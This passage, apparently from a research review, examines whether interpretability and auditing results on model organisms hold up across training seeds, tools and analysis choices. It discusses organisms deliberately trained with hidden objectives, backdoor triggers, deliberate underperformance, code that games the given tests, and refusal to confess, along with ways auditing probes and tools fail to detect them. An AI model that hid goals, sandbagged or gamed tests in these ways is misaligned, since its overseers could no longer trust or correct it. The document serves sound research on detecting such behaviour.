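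Emergent misalignment, too, sometimes appears with one seed and not another, as Schreiber and Goldstein found with insecure code. Researchers who run several seeds should therefore report the result for each. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) repeats its experiments with three seeds and reports the mean. This is better than a single run, but the mean alone doesn't show whether all three organisms were similar or two became misaligned and one didn't.

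### Seeds in the tools themselves

An interpretability finding can change with the seed used to train the autoencoder, even when the organism stays the same. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their seed. In one example from Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per autoencoder, only 30% of the features were shared. The follow-up on misaligned Llama and Qwen models used ready-made autoencoders, so it didn't test the effect of the autoencoder's seed.

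The missing 70% may matter less than it seems. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that features which reappear across seeds carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. The unstable features have little individual effect and mostly respond to rare, superficial patterns in the text. As a group, though, they reflect structure that does reappear, and each autoencoder divides that structure into features differently. A claim about a small set of directions may therefore hold under a new seed even when a claim about a single feature doesn't.

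Matching features by their direction isn't enough to establish whether the seed changes the mechanism. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), which studied a vision model, recommends also checking whether ablating the matched feature has the same effect on the output. The comparison also needs a baseline from autoencoders trained on the same model with different seeds. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) found a cosine similarity of only 0.071 when comparing autoencoders, but it had no such baseline, so the low figure could be ordinary training noise.

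Circuits also depend on the sample of prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) argues that a circuit is a statistical estimate and notes that researchers seldom report its uncertainty. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that the circuit changes with a new batch of similar prompts and also when the prompts are rephrased. A better estimation method greatly reduced the variation between batches. The variation from rephrasing is harder to fix, because differently worded prompts tend to activate different circuits in the model. A circuit found with one style of trigger prompt may therefore not explain a model organism's behaviour under another style.

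### How many seeds are enough?

Suppose that an organism's rate of misaligned answers varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If $s$ is the standard deviation estimated from $n$ runs, the 95% interval for the mean is

$$\bar x \pm t_{n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}$$

where $t_{n-1}$ is 4.30 for three runs and 2.26 for ten. It is larger for small samples because a few runs give a poor estimate of $s$. If researchers already know the standard deviation from earlier work, they can use 1.96 instead.

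| Seeds | Interval if the standard deviation is known | Interval if estimated from these runs | Chance of missing an outcome that occurs in one seed in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±9.8 points | Impossible to calculate | 80% |
| 3 | ±5.7 points | ±12.4 points | 51% |
| 10 | ±3.1 points | ±3.6 points | 11% |

Three seeds are enough to detect severe instability, but the estimate of the mean is still very uncertain. The last column matters most for results like the presidents backdoor, where each run either succeeds or fails, so the mean doesn't describe either outcome.

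Sampling more answers from one organism can't replace more seeds. If the true rate is about 20% and the answers are independent, 400 answers from one organism give a standard error of 5.4 points, counting both sampling noise and variation between seeds. Collecting 4,000 answers reduces it only to 5.0. Collecting 40 answers from each of ten organisms, still 400 in total, reduces it to 2.5.

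## Do different interpretability methods agree about the same organism?

Two researchers can reach different conclusions about the same organism, with identical weights, because they analysed it differently. On one AuditBench organism, for example, an investigator identified the hidden behaviour in 14 of 16 attempts with one tool and in 8 of 16 with another. Much of this disagreement is harmless because the tools measure different things. It is a serious problem when two methods give conflicting answers to the same question, as sometimes happens when researchers try to trace a behaviour to particular parts of a network.

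### The choices in an analysis

Applying a tool to an organism involves at least eight decisions. The table shows how Sheshadri and colleagues made them for AuditBench.

| Choice | In AuditBench | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 12 tools, five of which read or alter activations | Tools respond to different things in the network |
| Layer | 40 for steering and activation oracles, 50 for the logit lens and sparse autoencoders | Information may be readable in one layer and not in another |
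| Token position | For the logit lens, only positions where layer 50 and the final layer make very different predictions | Most positions contain nothing useful |
| Prompts | 50 general questions | A behaviour with a narrow trigger may leave no sign on general prompts |
| Reference model | None | Some tools find far more in the difference between two models |
| Judge | Claude models | Another judge may be stricter |
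| Threshold | Discard positions where the autoencoder's features score below 0.4 for coherence | A low threshold lets in noise and a high one removes evidence |
| Knowledge of the answer | The investigator doesn't know the behaviour, but a classifier used to develop the tools does | Recognising evidence for a known answer is easier than finding the answer |

Other defensible settings exist for every row. Wang and colleagues reported each tool's best score across the layers they tried, but they tried three layers for the logit lens and only two for the activation oracle, which gave the lens an extra chance at a high score. Researchers can also usually choose whether to use a reference model. Four of the five techniques that Szablewski and colleagues considered work with or without one.

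### Which tools helped in AuditBench

Each AuditBench behaviour appears in four organisms built on Llama-3.3-70B, two trained on transcripts and two on synthetic documents. To stop the organisms from confessing, Sheshadri and colleagues either finetuned them on answers with the confessions edited out or used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which also uses the original confessions as examples to avoid. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the organism, and it examined each organism 16 times with each extra tool.

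| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with generated inputs | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's turn, with generated inputs | 53.2% |
| Prefilling the start of an answer, with generated inputs | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use the network's internals. In each, a second language model writes up to 100 varied inputs, runs them all and returns the organism's responses. The way researchers packaged a technique mattered more than the technique itself. When the investigator had to write its own inputs, the same three techniques scored 34.5% to 35.0%, no better than ordinary chat.

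The effect of the five tools that use activations depended on the organism's training. On organisms trained on documents and then finetuned not to confess, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on organisms trained on transcripts and then finetuned the same way, and they lowered the success rate on KTO organisms by nearly four percentage points.

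Part of this pattern may come from tuning. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the organisms, none trained with KTO, and the results appear to include those 12. The tools' settings could therefore be better suited to organisms trained without KTO.

The averages also hide large differences between behaviours. One organism opposes AI regulation when it discusses specific laws. The investigator identified this in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting alone, 8 with sparse autoencoders and 14 with activation oracles, though this organism was one of the 12 used for tuning. Another behaviour is giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. None of the activation tools helped identify it, but making the organism write the user's turn exposed it in 15 of 16 attempts on one version, because the invented users said they worked at Anthropic.

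The effect of Petri's transcripts also varied by behavior. They lowered the average success rate, but the investigator identified excessive deference to users more often with them (41 of 64 attempts, up from 17). It identified a concern for animal welfare less often (37, down from 60).

### From a tool's output to the right conclusion

A tool can bring up the right evidence without helping the investigator, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. Sometimes the investigator barely used the tool. For example, it never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

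Other tools distracted the investigator. After reading Petri's summaries, it questioned the organism about a third as often as usual, and in half of these runs it used its questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Organisms steered towards honesty often claimed misalignment they didn't have, which sent the investigator after false leads.

The investigator also misread good evidence. One organism cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the given tests. The sparse autoencoder produced features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and coding.

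The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, was one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a stronger one might narrow this gap. AuditBench's success rates measure a tool and an investigator together, so a low score doesn't show that the tool found nothing.

### Tools against the organism's own explanation

A high score can also mislead, because a tool adds nothing if it finds an explanation the organism would give when asked. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by training organisms to explain their behaviour well, badly or not at all.

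Wang and colleagues later retrained 80 of these organisms. The full set has 720, and their hidden yes-or-no rules cover buying cars, choosing films and judging whether a request breaks a policy. A third of the organisms learned only to answer, a third learned to answer and give the true reason, and a third learned to answer and give a false reason based on details that play no part in the rule.

Every investigator saw the same ten inputs with the organism's answers, and most also received one further kind of information about those inputs. GPT-5.1 proposed a rule, and GPT-4.1 applied it to 90 new inputs. Zhong and colleagues proved a limit on how much a tool can help in such a test. Let $D$ be the ten answered inputs, $V$ the organism's explanation, $W$ the tool's output, and $Y$ the organism's answer to a new input $X$. The best achievable accuracy then satisfies

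$$\text{Acc}^\star(D,V,W)-\text{Acc}^\star(D,V)\;\le\;\sqrt{\tfrac12\, I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}$$

where $I$ is the information that $W$ gives about $Y$ beyond what $D$, $V$ and $X$ already give. If the explanation already reveals the rule, $I$ is zero and no tool can improve on it.

The table gives the percentage of new answers that investigators predicted correctly.

| Extra information | Organism gives no reason | True reason | False reason |
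|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Organism's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the organism gave its true reason, asking it for that reason worked at least as well as any tool. In the other two groups, only the gradient methods helped. These methods estimate how much a small change to each part of the input would shift the organism's answer between yes and no. Relevance patching is a refined version of this approach.

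Even this advantage is modest. The 90% margins are about two points either way. A simple program was given the fact that the rule was a decision tree and searched for trees that fitted the ten answers. It scored 77.1, 76.3 and 78.5 without access to the organism's internals, and relevance patching beat it by only 0.2 to 3.1 points.

Zhong and colleagues also found out why the tools gave different results. In 80 car-buying organisms, they analysed what explained the variation in the scores each tool gave to details such as brand and colour. With relevance patching, whether the detail was part of the hidden rule explained about 56% of the variation, and which detail it was explained 3%. With the logit lens, the figures were about 2% and 47%. The logit lens mostly picked up what the prompt was about, while relevance patching picked up what the decision depended on, so their results can differ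 and both be correct.

A similar problem appears outside model organisms. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested three methods on behaviours nobody had planted: activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and a tool that describes activations in plain English. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". An investigator had to predict whether an edit like this would change the behaviour.

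None of the three tools improved the predictions, although all three had helped investigators find planted behaviours. The result held with investigators from three companies, and a night of automated tuning by Claude Fable 5 didn't change it. The outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever described one as causing the other. These tools may be good at identifying the topic of an organism's training but poor at explaining why it behaves as it does.

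### Probes that read the words

A probe can score well by detecting text that reveals the behaviour. For example, if a system prompt contains an instruction to underperform, the model's activations will reflect that instruction whether or not they represent the underperformance itself.

*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (ICML 2026) tested probes for deliberate underperformance, flattery and bias. Removing the tokens that revealed the behaviour, such as system prompts and written reasoning, lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points. The paper also trained organisms that show a behaviour without ever mentioning it. The probes scored 0.58 on the biased organisms, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered tests, and 0.51 on the underperforming ones, compared with 0.89.

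The missing text may not fully explain the organisms' low scores, because finetuning can also weaken a probe. Cooney and colleagues' "did you lie?" probe did worse on finetuned organisms than on ordinary models prompted to keep the same secret. But the filtering experiments don't have this problem and show a clear loss.

*The Illusion of Intent*, from the same conference, reports a more extreme case, in which removing the most predictive words cut the AUROC of probes for malicious requests from 1.0 to below 0.10. Guessing would score about 0.5, so the probes still responded to something in the text but ranked nearly every pair of malicious and non-malicious requests the wrong way round. Anthropic's defection probes need the same check, since every prompt on which the organism would defect contained its trigger.

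### Audits that alter the organism

Some audits change the model they are examining. Honesty training is meant to make an organism reveal its secret. After such training, the organism that obeyed coded instructions confessed far more often but mostly stopped obeying them. A higher LoRA rank didn't prevent this. Simple behaviours can also be lost. An organism trained never to say "smile" said it on 175 of 200 prompts after finetuning on 4,000 ordinary examples.

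If an activation oracle reports a hidden objective before honesty training and a probe finds none afterwards, both results may be correct, because the training changed the model. To avoid mistaking such a change for disagreement between methods, researchers can measure how often the organism shows the behaviour again after the audit, and count a confession only if the organism showed the behaviour in the same conversation.

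### 15,840 ways to find a circuit

The most thorough evidence on how analysis choices affect findings comes from circuit discovery. Researchers score each connection in a network by how much the output changes when they replace the signal it carries, then keep the connections with the highest scores. They can replace the signal with zero, an average, or the signal from another prompt. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that setting neurons to zero and replacing their values with ones from other inputs led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons.

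*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) ran a preregistered multiverse analysis on one model, GPT-2 small, and one task, completing sentences about people like John and Mary with a name. Mahale varied seven choices, including the search method, replacement signal, measure of success, size threshold and sample of prompts. Every option came from published software. One search method always crashed, leaving 15,840 specifications.

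A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the network the behaviour occurs and how spread out it is. For $N$ specifications, of which $n_c$ lead to statement $c$, the chance that two of them disagree is

$$F = 1-\frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

This came to 73%. The most common statement, from 41% of specifications, was that the behaviour was in the early layers and widely distributed. The next most common, from 28%, was that it was in a few components in the late layers. A typical pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections.

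More than half of the specifications produced no circuit because nothing passed their threshold. This almost never happened with one measure of success but happened 78% of the time with another, so the remaining results overrepresent the first measure. Fixing the measure in advance reduced disagreement from 73% to 59%, more than fixing any other choice did. Fixing the random sample of prompts hardly reduced it.

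The two leading statements, which Mahale describes as contradictory, come largely from circuits of very different sizes. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, and all 2,692 circuits with at least 5,000 connections led to the same early-layer statement. A researcher who keeps only the ten strongest connections is asking a different question from one who keeps 10,000, so both statements could be right.

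Comparing circuits of equal size is fairer, and it lowers the disagreement to 27% averaged over all sizes. That average includes the largest circuits, which never disagree. At each size up to 2,000 connections, between 34% and 58% of pairs led to different statements. Random circuits disagree more often at small sizes (64% to 73% up to 200 connections), so the methods do find something. But analysts who want the same kind of circuit for the same behaviour would still often end up with different statements.

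Circuits that look different might still do the same job. Mahale checked whether they get the same prompts right and found that they agreed hardly more than expected by chance, given their accuracy. But the smallest circuits were right only about half the time. If they can barely do the task, their low agreement is weak evidence about whether the full network has one mechanism or several.

### Different circuits, same computation

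Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found circuits that differ in structure but are interchangeable. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for the task of copying a token from earlier in a sequence. They changed only how common the tokens were in the models' training data.

The model doesn't seem to handle rare and common tokens separately, even though their circuits contained different connections. Connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and in all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most conditions were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers also trained small models that did use two mechanisms, and their tests detected the difference, so the tests weren't simply too weak.

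The result from Makou and colleagues doesn't show that Mahale's circuits are interchangeable, because they used only one search method, while Mahale varied the method and many other things.

Equal accuracy doesn't establish that either. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, two defensible settings produced circuits of 10 and 28 connections for a task in which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has to name a later year. The circuits had error rates of 20% and 19% but shared only about three connections. They could be two parts of one redundant mechanism, or one of them could be an artefact of the search.

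### When disagreement matters

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) defines two explanations as incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but describe different computations. More data won't necessarily settle such a conflict. The paper reports many circuits that perfectly reproduced the behaviour of a tiny network trained on a simple logical function, and several valid interpretations of each circuit.

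By this definition, most of the disagreement between auditing tools is harmless. The logit lens and relevance patching produced different results on the Pando organisms because the logit lens reflects the topic, while relevance patching reflects the decision. An investigator that fails to find an organism's opposition to AI regulation hasn't shown that the organism lacks it.

The false admissions under honesty steering are damaging because they give the investigator a wrong account of the organism's hidden behaviour. In AuditBench, the researchers can tell which answer is wrong because they planted the behaviour. They don't know the correct mechanism in advance, so when two circuits of the same size point to different layers, only further experiments can show which is right, or whether both are.

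None of these circuit studies used a model organism, but the same test would work on one. Suppose another ranking method picked five attention heads other than the five Haseeb and Tahir identified, and replacing them reduced misaligned answers just as much. Replacing either set would disrupt the behaviour, but neither result would show that those five heads were *the* mechanism.

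## How would a specification curve for a model-organism finding be built?

Mahale ran thousands of analyses on one ordinary language model, while Szablewski and colleagues trained dozens of organisms and reported mainly the best layer for each. A specification curve for a model-organism finding would combine the two approaches. Researchers would train the organism under every reasonable recipe, analyse each version in every reasonable way, and plot all the estimates in order of size.

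Specification curve analysis needs some changes to work for model organisms. The hurricane analyses all used one dataset, but here some choices, such as the training seed, produce a new model, while others, such as the interpretability method, only change how the same model is measured. Hundreds of estimates can therefore come from a few dozen models, and a curve that treats them as independent will make the finding look far more certain than it is.

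### Turn the claim into one number

A claim such as "the behaviour is readable from the activations" is too vague to plot on a specification curve. Bell and colleagues define a machine-learning multiverse by a set of choices and a function that returns one number for each combination of those choices. The number has to measure the effect being claimed. In their optimiser study, it was the difference in accuracy between SGD and Adam.

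For a tool claim, the number plotted could be the share of the logit lens's probability on relevant words, or the difference in an investigator's success rate with and without the tool. For a mechanism claim like Haseeb and Tahir's, it could be the drop in misaligned answers when researchers replace five attention heads, minus the drop when they replace five random heads. For a convergence claim, it could be the cosine similarity between two organisms' misalignment directions, minus the similarity between two organisms trained on harmless data.

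Each tool needs its own curve unless their scores share a scale. An activation oracle's accuracy runs from 0 to 100% and a steering grade from 1 to 5, so ranking them together would be meaningless.

### List training choices and analysis choices separately

The table shows a plausible list for a claim about the logit lens. The six combinations of objective and unrelated data are the six recipes that Szablewski and colleagues applied to finished models.

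| Kind | Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Objective | DPO, transcripts, synthetic documents | 3 |
| Training | Unrelated data | None, or as much as the relevant data | 2 |
| Training | Base model | OLMo 2 1B, Gemma 3 1B | 2 |
| Training | Seed | Any three | 3 |
| Analysis | Layer | Middle, second to last, last | 3 |
| Analysis | Reference model | Checkpoint from before DPO, or a sibling with ordinary DPO | 2 |
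| Analysis | Text for comparing activations | Chat data, web text | 2 |
| Analysis | Judge of relevant words | Two different language models | 2 |

The training choices give 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 models, and the analysis choices give 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 analyses of each. Some recipes don't fit this grid. For example, integrated DPO always contains unrelated data, so it has no unmixed version, and researchers would have to add it as a seventh recipe.

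Researchers should then remove options they can't defend, and write down why. For example, Szablewski and colleagues considered making preference data by swapping the labels on pairs in which only the rejected answer showed the behaviour. They abandoned this because it works only for behaviours already in the data. It also rewards answers that the original labels marked as less helpful or less safe.

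The curve should also exclude duplicate specifications. In the last layer, the Jacobian lens and the logit lens give identical results because there are no later layers to correct for. Counting both would give that layer extra weight without adding information.

A disappointing score isn't a good reason to drop an option. There is a principled reason to leave out early layers when using the logit lens, since it often gives nonsense there. But a researcher who decides this after seeing the curve is choosing the result. It would be better to decide beforehand, or using organisms with a different behaviour.

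Researchers could exclude damaged organisms using capability tests like those of Arcadia Alignment, provided they fix the cut-off before running any interpretability tool. They should also draw a second curve that includes the excluded organisms, since the damage may be a normal result of a popular recipe.

### Match the expression rate before looking inside

Learning rate and length of training are missing from the table because researchers need them to match the organisms' expression rates.

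A rule for "close enough" has to allow for sampling error. If an organism shows its behaviour at a true rate $p$ and researchers test it on $n$ prompts, the standard error of the measured rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With the 435 prompts that Szablewski and colleagues used, a measured rate of 30% has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. Two organisms with the same true rate could then have measured rates six points apart, so a stricter tolerance would be pointless without more prompts. Halving the standard error takes four times as many prompts.

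For distilled students, they accepted a checkpoint only if its rate was within one standard error of its teacher's and it showed the behaviour on fewer than 1.5% of unrelated prompts. The second condition matters because an organism that mentions submarines in response to unrelated prompts is easy to detect without any tool.

The judge's accuracy also limits the match. On labelled examples, the judge was right about 99% of the time for cakes and submarines but only 89% for Italian food. That 11% error rate is nearly as large as the target rate for Italian food, which is around 12%. But false positives must be rarer than the error rate suggests, because the ordinary OLMo model scored only about 3%.

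Changing the seed doesn't necessarily require retuning. In an earlier round of measurements on the cake organisms trained with unmixed DPO, the same settings gave rates of 26%, 30% and 28% under three data orders, and these differences are within sampling error.

A finding that holds at one matched rate may not hold at another. Szablewski and colleagues suggest training each behaviour at several matched rates, which would make the rate another training choice. With three rates, the example above would need 108 models instead of 36.

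### Train control organisms

The easiest way to estimate a noise floor is to apply the judge for one behaviour to organisms trained on another, as Szablewski and colleagues did, but this can set the floor too low. When they applied sparse autoencoders to models' own activations on prompts about food or the military, the original Gemma, which had not been trained to favour Italian dishes or submarines, scored above the floor for both behaviours. An organism that scores above such a floor may only be responding to the topic of the prompt.

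A control organism is a stricter comparison. Researchers train it with the same recipe, base model, seed and number of steps as the real organism, but on data without the target behaviour. For a transcript recipe, they could keep the military questions and use answers that don't mention submarines. For a document recipe, they could write documents on the same subject without the false claims.

Preference training is harder to imitate. If the preferred and rejected answers were identical, the DPO loss would never change and the model would learn nothing. One solution is to have a language model reword the preferred answer without adding a submarine. Training would still reward a rewritten style, and the comparison would show whether the tool responds to the style or to the submarines.

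Let $A_{ta}$ be the score of the organism with training choices $t$ under analysis $a$, and $A^{0}_{ta}$ the score of its control. The estimate for that specification is

$$\hat\theta_{ta}=A_{ta}-A^{0}_{ta}$$

The controls also make a joint test possible. If the target behaviour made no difference to the tool, it wouldn't matter which member of a pair we called the organism and which the control. Researchers can therefore swap the labels at random within each pair, keep all 24 analyses of a model together, and recompute a summary $T$ of the whole curve, such as its median. After $B$ rounds, the p-value is

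$$p=\frac{1+\sum_{b=1}^{B}\mathbf 1[T_b\ge T_{\text{obs}}]}{B+1}$$

The permutation test needs a reasonable number of models. With five pairs there are only 2⁵ = 32 possible labellings, so the exact p-value can't fall below about 0.03, however clear the result is and however many analyses are added.

### Count models, not specifications

With 36 models and 24 analyses of each, the curve has 864 specifications but only 36 independently trained models. If one training run happens to produce an organism that is easy to interpret, all 24 of its estimates will probably be high.

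Suppose any two analyses of the same model have a correlation of $\rho$. For estimating an average, $N$ specifications with $m$ per model are worth about

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $N=864$ and $m=24$, that is 69 if $\rho$ is 0.5 and 40 if it is 0.9. As the analyses come to agree perfectly, it falls to 36.

To get a realistic interval for the median, researchers should resample whole models. Within each of the 12 combinations of objective, mixing and base model, they draw three seeds with replacement, keep every analysis of the chosen models, and recompute the median. They repeat this a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the medians as the interval. With only three seeds per combination, this method underestimates the variance of an average by about a third, so the interval will be somewhat too narrow.

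Even 36 can overstate the sample size. An interval from resampling seeds shows how much the result might change if someone repeated the same 12 recipes, but not what would happen with a new recipe. For a claim about base models in general, the sample size is two (OLMo and Gemma), however many seeds are used. If all the organisms were trained on one dataset, the curve also can't show how the result would differ with another.

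Convergence claims inflate the apparent sample size further because they are based on pairs of models. Thirty-six organisms form 630 pairs, but each organism appears in 35 of them, so one unusual model can shift many estimates. Resampling models instead of pairs also accounts for this dependence.

### Summarise the curve

Three summaries cover most of what readers need. Write $\hat\theta_s$ for the estimate from specification $s$. The median of all $N$ estimates gives a typical result. The share above the noise floor is

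$$F=\frac1N\sum_{s=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[\hat\theta_s>c_s\big]$$

where $c_s$ is the noise floor for that specification's tool and settings. If the estimates are already differences from controls, researchers can use the spread among several controls to set the floor.

The share of variance due to one choice $X_j$, such as the layer, is

$$V_j=\frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb E[\hat\theta\mid X_j]\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta)}$$

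Researchers compute the share of variance explained by a choice by averaging the estimates for each of its options, taking the variance of those averages, and dividing by the variance of all the estimates. This is straightforward in a grid where every option appears equally often. If some combinations are missing, the averages for different options cover different mixtures of the other choices, so a regression that includes all the choices is safer.

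$V_j$ misses effects that depend on another choice. If mixing in unrelated data raised scores in one layer and lowered them equally in another, its share would be zero. Bell and colleagues therefore also report a total effect, which includes combinations with other choices:

$$V_j^{\text{total}}=1-\frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb E[\hat\theta\mid \text{all choices except }X_j]\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta)}$$

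The sparse-autoencoder results of Szablewski and colleagues show how much the share above the floor can depend on the analysis. They ran 12 Gemma organisms on two sets of prompts and compared each with the original Gemma, scoring both how many of the active features were relevant and how much of the total activation the relevant ones carried.

| Prompts | Score | Organisms above the noise floor |
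|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the behaviour | Share of active features | 1 of 12 |
| Unrelated to the behaviour | Share of activation | 0 of 12 |
| About food or the military | Share of active features | 5 of 12 |
| About food or the military | Share of activation | 6 of 12 |

Results from the two sets of prompts belong on separate curves because the sets test different things, and the combined figure of 12 out of 48 would be misleading. Unrelated prompts test whether an auditor could discover the behaviour with no prior suspicion, while prompts about the military test whether someone who already suspects a military topic could find the submarines.

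The 1 in 12 is also weak evidence. The noise floor was the estimated 95th percentile of the control scores, so about one score in 20 should exceed it by chance. If the 12 were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 46%. The floors were also imprecise, since each came from seven control scores. Some were above all seven, and others were below several of them.

The usual two-panel plot still works, but the dots should be marked by model, for example by colour, and larger marks could show each model's average. Plotting the control organisms' scores behind the curve would let readers see the noise. Failed runs should also appear, perhaps along the edge, because how often a recipe fails is part of the result.

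### A worked curve from five submarine organisms

Szablewski and colleagues published logit-lens scores for five OLMo submarine organisms at three layers each, which makes 15 specifications. Each score is computed from activation differences and is the share of the lens's probability on relevant words. The ordering and summaries below are new calculations from those scores, not results from their paper.

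| Order | Score | Objective | Unrelated data | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005% | Integrated DPO | Mixed | 7 |
| 2 | 0.024% | DPO | Mixed | 7 |
| 3 | 0.029% | DPO | Unmixed | 7 |
| 4 | 0.043% | Transcripts | Unmixed | 7 |
| 5 | 0.048% | Transcripts | Mixed | 7 |
| 6 | 0.33% | Transcripts | Unmixed | 14 |
| 7 | 0.75% | Transcripts | Mixed | 14 |
| 8 | 1.2% | Integrated DPO | Mixed | 14 |
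| 9 | 3.4% | Integrated DPO | Mixed | 15 |
| 10 | 7.3% | DPO | Mixed | 14 |
| 11 | 9.5% | DPO | Mixed | 15 |
| 12 | 10.1% | DPO | Unmixed | 14 |
| 13 | 16.2% | Transcripts | Mixed | 15 |
| 14 | 20.8% | DPO | Unmixed | 15 |
| 15 | 68.7% | Transcripts | Unmixed | 15 |

The median is 1.2%. A bar chart of each organism's best layer would show five scores with a median of 16.2%, more than 13 times as high. All five come from layer 15, the last layer. An auditor who used layer 7, in the middle of the network, would have seen almost nothing in any organism.

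The bar chart would also hide a reversal between layers 14 and 15. The organism trained on unmixed transcripts has by far the highest score in layer 15 (68.7%) but the lowest of the five in layer 14 (0.33%). In layer 14, both ordinary DPO organisms are much easier to read than either transcript organism. Researchers who used only layer 14, the second-to-last layer, could have reported in good faith that transcripts produce the less readable organisms.

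The curve also bears on the dispute about unrelated data. For DPO, the mixed organism scores lower than the unmixed one in all three layers. For transcripts, it scores lower in layer 15 but slightly higher in the other two, so whether mixing "hides" the behaviour depends on the layer examined.

The shares of variance are less clear-cut because they depend on the scale. The table gives them for the plain percentages and for their logarithms, where going from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as going from 1% to 10%. The last column shows the average share each source would get if the 15 scores were shuffled at random.

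| Source of variation | Plain scale | Logarithmic scale | Random shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | 37% | 87% | 14% |
| Recipe | 19% | 5% | 29% |
| Particular combinations of layer and recipe | 44% | 9% | 57% |

On the plain scale, the single score of 68.7% accounts for about 80% of the variance. On the logarithmic scale, the tiny scores in layer 7 dominate, although the differences between them are probably mostly noise. Neither scale is wrong, but a researcher who reported only one could make the layer look like either a moderate influence or almost the only one.

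A choice with more options gets a larger share by chance, so the last column shows the share that random scores would produce. The recipe's 19% is below that, which means no recipe is consistently easy or hard to read across the three layers. The recipe still matters, because the differences between recipes within layer 15 are very large.

Dropping layer 7 would raise the median from 1.2% to 8.4%. Both numbers are defensible, so researchers have to decide before seeing the results whether to drop the layer.

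There are only five models, one per recipe. Resampling the models, with each one's three layers kept together, gives a 95% interval for the median from 0.33% to 9.5%. Even this interval is rough, because it treats the five recipes as a random sample of the recipes that someone might have used. The standard errors in the paper are much smaller (six percentage points for the score of 68.7%), but they describe variation between token positions in one model, so we can't use them to estimate what a second training run would have scored.

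### Keep the cost down

A small team could train enough models of this size to build a complete curve for one behaviour. The 36 organisms in the example would take about 18 hours on one A100 GPU. Training a control for each would add another 18 hours in total, and tuning the expression rates would add more. For comparison, Szablewski and colleagues estimate that their whole project used about 192 hours on H100 GPUs and 62 on A100s. The same conclusion wouldn't hold for models with 70 billion parameters, which take far more compute to train.

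The analyses differ widely in the compute and time they need. One pass over the comparison text gives the activation differences for every layer, so testing the logit lens on another layer adds little beyond the judge's time. Steering takes far more. Szablewski and colleagues repeated it 16 times per organism, each time generating six steered and six unsteered answers to each of 20 prompts, which makes 3,840 answers before an investigator reads any of them. The activation oracle needed 240 investigator calls per organism.

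Running every analysis on every model is therefore often a poor use of money. If training a model costs $c_T$ and each analysis costs $c_A$, standard sampling theory gives the best number of randomly chosen analyses per model for estimating the average:

$$m^*=\sqrt{\frac{c_T}{c_A}\cdot\frac{\sigma_A^2}{\sigma_T^2}}$$

Here $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance between models and $\sigma_A^2$ the variance between analyses of the same model. Suppose that training takes 30 minutes, an analysis takes two, and the two variances are equal. Then $m^*$ is about four analyses per model. In the time needed to train 36 models and run 24 analyses on each, researchers could train 73 models and run four analyses on each, which would cut the variance of the average by about 40%. They should choose the analyses so that each option appears about equally often. If the main question is the effect of one particular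 analysis choice, they would want more analyses per model.

For choices on a continuous scale, such as the proportion of unrelated data, Bell and colleagues' method of training at some settings and predicting the results at the rest is more efficient than a grid. They show the benefit of exploring the whole range with a simple breast-cancer classifier that has two adjustable settings. A search for the best accuracy suggested one small region of good settings. A search of the same size that aimed to reduce uncertainty found that this region was part of a long plateau of settings that worked about as well. Someone who tunes a tool for its best score on an organism could make the opposite mistake and never learn how narrow the range of good settings is.

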